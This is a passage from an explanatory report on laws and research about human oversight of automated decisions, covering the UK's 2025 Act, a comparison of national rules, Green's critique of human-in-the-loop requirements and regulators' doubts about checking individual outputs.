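### The United Kingdom

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU and has since loosened it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect on February 5, 2026, organisations may fully automate most decisions that significantly affect people, which Article 22 had generally banned. They must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene if they ask. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

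The Act is stricter about what counts as human involvement. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", so a decision that a person merely rubber-stamps should still fall under the rules. When judging this, an organisation must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful. The Act itself does not specify how much a reviewer must know or do.

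These definitions might not cover how DWP's model selects which requests for benefit advances to check, which is where it treated nationalities differently. An employee who reads a request and refuses it without seeing the model's rating is probably meaningfully involved. Automatic approvals have no such involvement, but few claimants would contest being paid. The model mainly affects honest claimants by delaying them, and a typical extra wait of one day may not count as a significant effect. The SCHUFA ruling could support a broader reading, but it came after Britain had left the EU and does not bind British courts.

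The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, held an inquiry and concluded in September that existing British law leaves gaps in protection (*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, 2026). The committee rejects the idea that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop amounts to meaningful involvement, in a passage on automated decisions that Crick (2026) quotes in *Human rights in the loop*. It wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output.

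Tom Crick, chief scientific adviser at a British government department, adds in a personal capacity that reviewers need permission and the practical power to act on their view in the time available. Hiding the AI's answer from reviewers, as DWP does, gives them some of the independence that the committee seeks.

The committee made 20 formal recommendations. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) lists an AI bill, prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights, and a duty to tell people when AI significantly affects them. The committee also wants developers to share the duty to prevent harm, because it thinks they can too easily pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. None of these recommendations is law. The government's deadline to respond passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks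 to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

### Rules compared

| Law or rule | Trigger | Duty | Who must comply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Avoid such decisions unless an exception applies, with human intervention on request in most of those cases | Organisations that handle personal data | Applies since May 2018 |
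| EU: AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk AI system | Design for effective oversight and assign competent reviewers | Developers and organisations that use the system | Applies from December 2027, or August 2028 in products |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Inform the person and offer human intervention and a way to contest | Organisations that handle personal data | Applies since February 2026 |
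| US: White House budget office memo M-25-21 | AI that is a main basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety | Provide human oversight, trained staff and a route of appeal | Federal agencies | Agencies had until April 2026 |
| California: privacy regulations | Technology that replaces human decisions on jobs, loans, housing, education or health care | Let people opt out or, in many cases, appeal to a human | Larger businesses under state privacy law | Businesses must comply from January 2027 |
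| California: Physicians Make Decisions Act | AI that helps judge whether care is medically necessary | Leave any denial to a physician or other licensed professional | Health insurers | Applies since January 2025 |
| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal decision with high or very high impact | Have a human make the final decision | Federal departments | In force since 2019 |
| China: Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | Automated decision with a major effect on someone's rights | Explain on request, and let the person refuse a machine-only decision | Organisations that handle personal data | Applies since November 2021 |
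| South Korea: Personal Information Protection Act, Article 37-2 | Fully automated decision with a significant effect | Explain on request, and in some cases let the person refuse | Organisations that handle personal data | Applies since March 2024 |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | High-impact AI, such as loan screening | Arrange human management and supervision | AI businesses | Applies since January 2026 |
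| Japan: AI Guidelines for Business | Business use of AI | Consider bringing in human judgment | Businesses, voluntarily | Published April 2024 |
| Brazil: General Data Protection Law, Article 20 | Solely automated decision that affects someone's interests | Review on request, not necessarily by a human | Organisations that handle personal data | Applies since September 2020 |

The United States has no general federal right to a human decision. The memo in the table binds government agencies but not private companies, and an administration can replace it without Congress. It replaced a Biden-era memo that had lasted about a year. Some federal rules cover particular fields, such as Medicare Advantage, where a physician or another professional with suitable expertise must review a case before the insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. The UnitedHealth lawsuit shows that people can still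 dispute whether the professional or the software made the decision.

California's privacy regulations contain one of the most concrete legal descriptions of a reviewer. Technology does not count as replacing a human decision if the person involved knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A company can still avoid the rules by adding a reviewer, but only one who meets these conditions. A 2020 Washington State law on facial recognition similarly requires that high-impact decisions receive meaningful review from people who are trained and have the authority to change the result.

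Canada's federal directive requires more human involvement in decisions with greater impact. Departments rate each system's likely impact and publish the assessment. They may fully automate decisions with little impact, but in the two highest categories, "the final decision must be made by a human". Québec law requires businesses and public bodies that make a decision exclusively by automated means to tell the person affected and, if asked, explain the main reasons. They must also let the person put their case to an employee who can review the decision.

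In China, people have the right to refuse a decision made only by a machine, but they must invoke it themselves, so they need to know that the decision was made that way. In 2022 the Supreme People's Court set a firmer rule for the courts, that AI may assist judges but may never decide cases in their place, however advanced it becomes.

South Korea also bases its rule on the kind of decision. Its general law on public administration lets an agency fully automate a decision if a statute allows it and the official has no discretion over the result. Software could therefore calculate a fixed fee but could not alone decide whether someone's circumstances justify an exception. The rule follows the argument that some decisions have no correct answer for a machine to find. It may also be easier to apply than a test of how meaningful someone's involvement was.

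Japan relies mainly on voluntary guidelines. Its 2025 AI law promotes AI research and use, and has no penalties for companies that leave people out of decisions. The voluntary guidelines advise businesses to consider involving human judgment at suitable points so that AI does not produce unfair results.

In 2019 Brazil's Congress tried to require that a person handle requests to review automated decisions, but the president vetoed the provision. A company can therefore answer an objection by running the case through software again. Yurrita and colleagues' loan experiment suggests that a second run can make the process seem fairer if the applicant supplies new information, but that rerunning the same data would help much less. In December 2024 the Brazilian Senate approved an AI bill that included a right to human review in high-risk cases and sent it to the lower house.

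Military rules require less human involvement than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. A Pentagon directive of January 2023 required autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it did not require a person to approve each attack. A commander may satisfy it by deciding where and when to activate a weapon. Many governments and campaigners favour "meaningful human control", but Green notes that there is no consensus on what this requires.

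### Green's case against oversight rules

Green's 2022 study of government algorithms examined 41 policy documents, including laws, bills, official guidance and court rulings. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised that officials keep their discretion, and the other seven required human involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that people cannot provide the intended protection under any of the three approaches.

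Restrictions on solely automated decisions do not cover most of the controversial systems, because a judge or caseworker already makes the final decision. A right to human intervention afterwards also relies on the people harmed by a decision to request a review, and many of them lack the knowledge or means to do so.

Officials who use their discretion often make decisions worse. Green cites research in which London police judged facial-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges have often overridden recommendations to release defendants, and have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

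Requirements for meaningful involvement usually assume that reviewers can override the system, understand it and weigh all the relevant information. Green argues that explanations can make people trust wrong outputs, and that automation bias survives training. An algorithm can also change what people consider important. In experiments, risk scores led judges, law students and members of the public to give more weight to risk. A score could therefore influence a judge's decision even if the judge rejects it.

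Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analyses mostly support Green on accuracy, although the child-welfare hotline case shows that reviewers can sometimes catch errors. Green also complained that no policy precisely defined meaningful oversight, but California's regulations now partly do so.

Green's other main argument is that promising human review makes flawed systems seem acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts rearrest, when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular. If a score isn't allowed to change any sentence, judges have no reason to use it, and if it does change sentences, the concerns about its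 quality still apply.

Agencies can also promote a system as better than people, then emphasise the role of people when someone criticises it. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but called it a "second opinion" when its limitations caused concern. When harm follows, the agency can blame front-line staff, who become the moral crumple zone.

Green adds that even perfect reviewers would not solve every problem. If a city objects to mass surveillance, correcting every false match does not address that objection and could even make the surveillance harder to oppose.

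### Proof and public approval before adoption

Green proposes shifting the burden from the reviewer to the institution. An agency would have to justify a system in writing before using it, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Some uses would be banned. For the rest, the human's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

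| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with algorithmic help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides most or all cases | People decide, with algorithmic help only if research shows a benefit |

A council that gives parking permits to everyone on certain streets could let reliable software decide. If permits depended on an applicant's caring responsibilities, officials should decide, and the council would need evidence before giving them an algorithm's advice. To be trustworthy, software would have to produce accurate and fair results in tests of the actual task, and the public would need access to its code, its training data and information about how it was developed.

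Green wants experiments on how well people and software work together before an agency adopts a system that relies on both. Developers would first test members of the public in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then the professionals who will use the system. The agency would adopt the system only if the results suggested that it improved decisions and that staff could do the checking expected of them. Monitoring would continue after adoption, for example to see whether overrides differ by race.

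As an example of public approval, Green points to a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology they want, discuss it at an open meeting and get the city council's consent. Federal agencies could use their existing process for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal, take comments and explain how they responded.

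Crick cites Crootof and colleagues (2023), whose work qualifies this argument. They observe that people in automated systems do more than correct errors, such as justifying decisions, slowing a process down or dealing with the people affected. A trial that measured only accuracy could lead to the removal of an official whose main value was listening to claimants. Green's table partly allows for this, since it keeps people in charge where discretion matters, but a claimant may also want a hearing about a decision that follows a fixed rule.

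Laux (2024) focuses instead on the institution around the reviewer, including its incentives, information and capacity. This suggests that some failures Green attributes to human limits may come from bad working conditions. Polish job centre clerks, for example, might have changed more profiles with more time and less fear of blame. That is a reason to improve the conditions, and the agency could still be required to show that the improved arrangement works, as Green demands.

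Proof also takes time. The full results of the Wisconsin bail trial appeared about five years after it ended. The trial's points system could stay the same throughout, but a language model may be replaced several times in that period. A trial also needs many cases if errors are rare. At an error rate of 1%, researchers would need about 10,000 decisions to see how reviewers handle 100 errors. Planting errors would reduce the number of decisions needed, but would also make errors more common than in real work.

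While an agency waits for proof about a new system, its existing decisions may be worse than those the system would produce. Green keeps human decision-making as the default in most cases, so an agency would need less evidence to continue making poor human decisions than to adopt a new algorithm. It could reduce this problem by testing its staff and the algorithm on the same cases.

Public approval has weaknesses too. Many people do not know that AI is used in benefit decisions, and those who attend council meetings may not be the people a fraud model would check. A majority could approve a system that mostly burdens a minority. The vote would then lend the system legitimacy, which is the effect Green criticises in promises of human review. Green accepts that robust public participation remains an open challenge. The British committee's proposal also calls for approval in advance, but it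 would depend less on public knowledge if a regulator gave that approval.

### Regulators' own doubts

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warned in September 2025 that rules based on overly simple assumptions about oversight can leave organisations with unclear duties. One such assumption is that a system will refer difficult cases to a person. When a benefits applicant's records conflict with their declared income, for example, a reviewer will see the case only if the system's designers built it to detect the conflict and refer the case.

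The EDPS also rejects the assumption that a person and a machine naturally make up for each other's weaknesses. It cites a warning by Crootof and colleagues that combining them can produce "the worst of both worlds". For example, a slow reviewer may hold up fast software, while the software's rigid categories stop the reviewer from considering what is unusual about a case.

The paper defines effective oversight as human involvement that has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. This is a higher standard than the laws in the table set. Even a careful reviewer with full authority would not meet it if the review did not improve decisions. However, the EDPS says it is not offering a legal interpretation, so the definition does not change what Article 22 requires.

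In May, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, doubted that checking individual outputs is enough for generative AI. They considered it more important that firms keep responsibility for the whole process.

Banks and insurers made a similar point to the Bank of England (2026) at three discussions in late 2025. Participants said that AI agents challenge the concept of a human in the loop, and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a whole system can do. The firms have an interest in this view because they would save money if they needed fewer reviewers, but approval fatigue gives their concern some support.

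The European Banking Authority has been meeting national authorities to ensure that bankers adequately oversee work that AI increasingly handles, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026). It is also concerned about repetitive back-office tasks, where people probably find it hardest to stay attentive.

Making a bank responsible for its whole lending process could reduce errors and give regulators someone to question, but it would not by itself give rejected applicants anyone to talk to. A regulator could therefore stop relying on human approval of every output and still keep applicants' right to talk to a human on request.

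### Evidence of compliance

Many of these laws are too new to have a track record. The AI Act's oversight duties have not started, and California's regulations on automated decisions take effect next month. The British rules are ten months old. South Korea's AI Basic Act is about a year old, and its government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Data Protection Report (2026) notes that EU authorities gained powers in August 2026 to enforce the parts of the AI Act that already apply, but can use them only where member states have set up those authorities.

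Article 22 has applied for much longer, but it took more than five years for the SCHUFA ruling to settle whether a credit score could count as a decision. The Dutch survey suggests that many people still do not know they can ask for human intervention. A company may therefore receive few requests because its customers are satisfied, or because they do not know that software refused them.

Regulators also have to decide what counts as compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may miss ineffective oversight, and experiments with reviewers, which are expensive and depend on the setting. The Polish job centres would have passed a checklist requiring clerks to meet each person and have the authority to change the profile, even though the clerks rarely changed one.

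*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that the law should distinguish between degrees of human involvement. That would at least stop an organisation from treating a person who clicks "approve" as equivalent to one who can question the system and investigate the case. A regulator would still need to find out which kind of reviewer the organisation employs, either from its records or by planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has already issued a guideline on Article 14, but such guidance can only set out what companies should arrange, and evidence that the arrangements work has to come from their reviewers' decisions.
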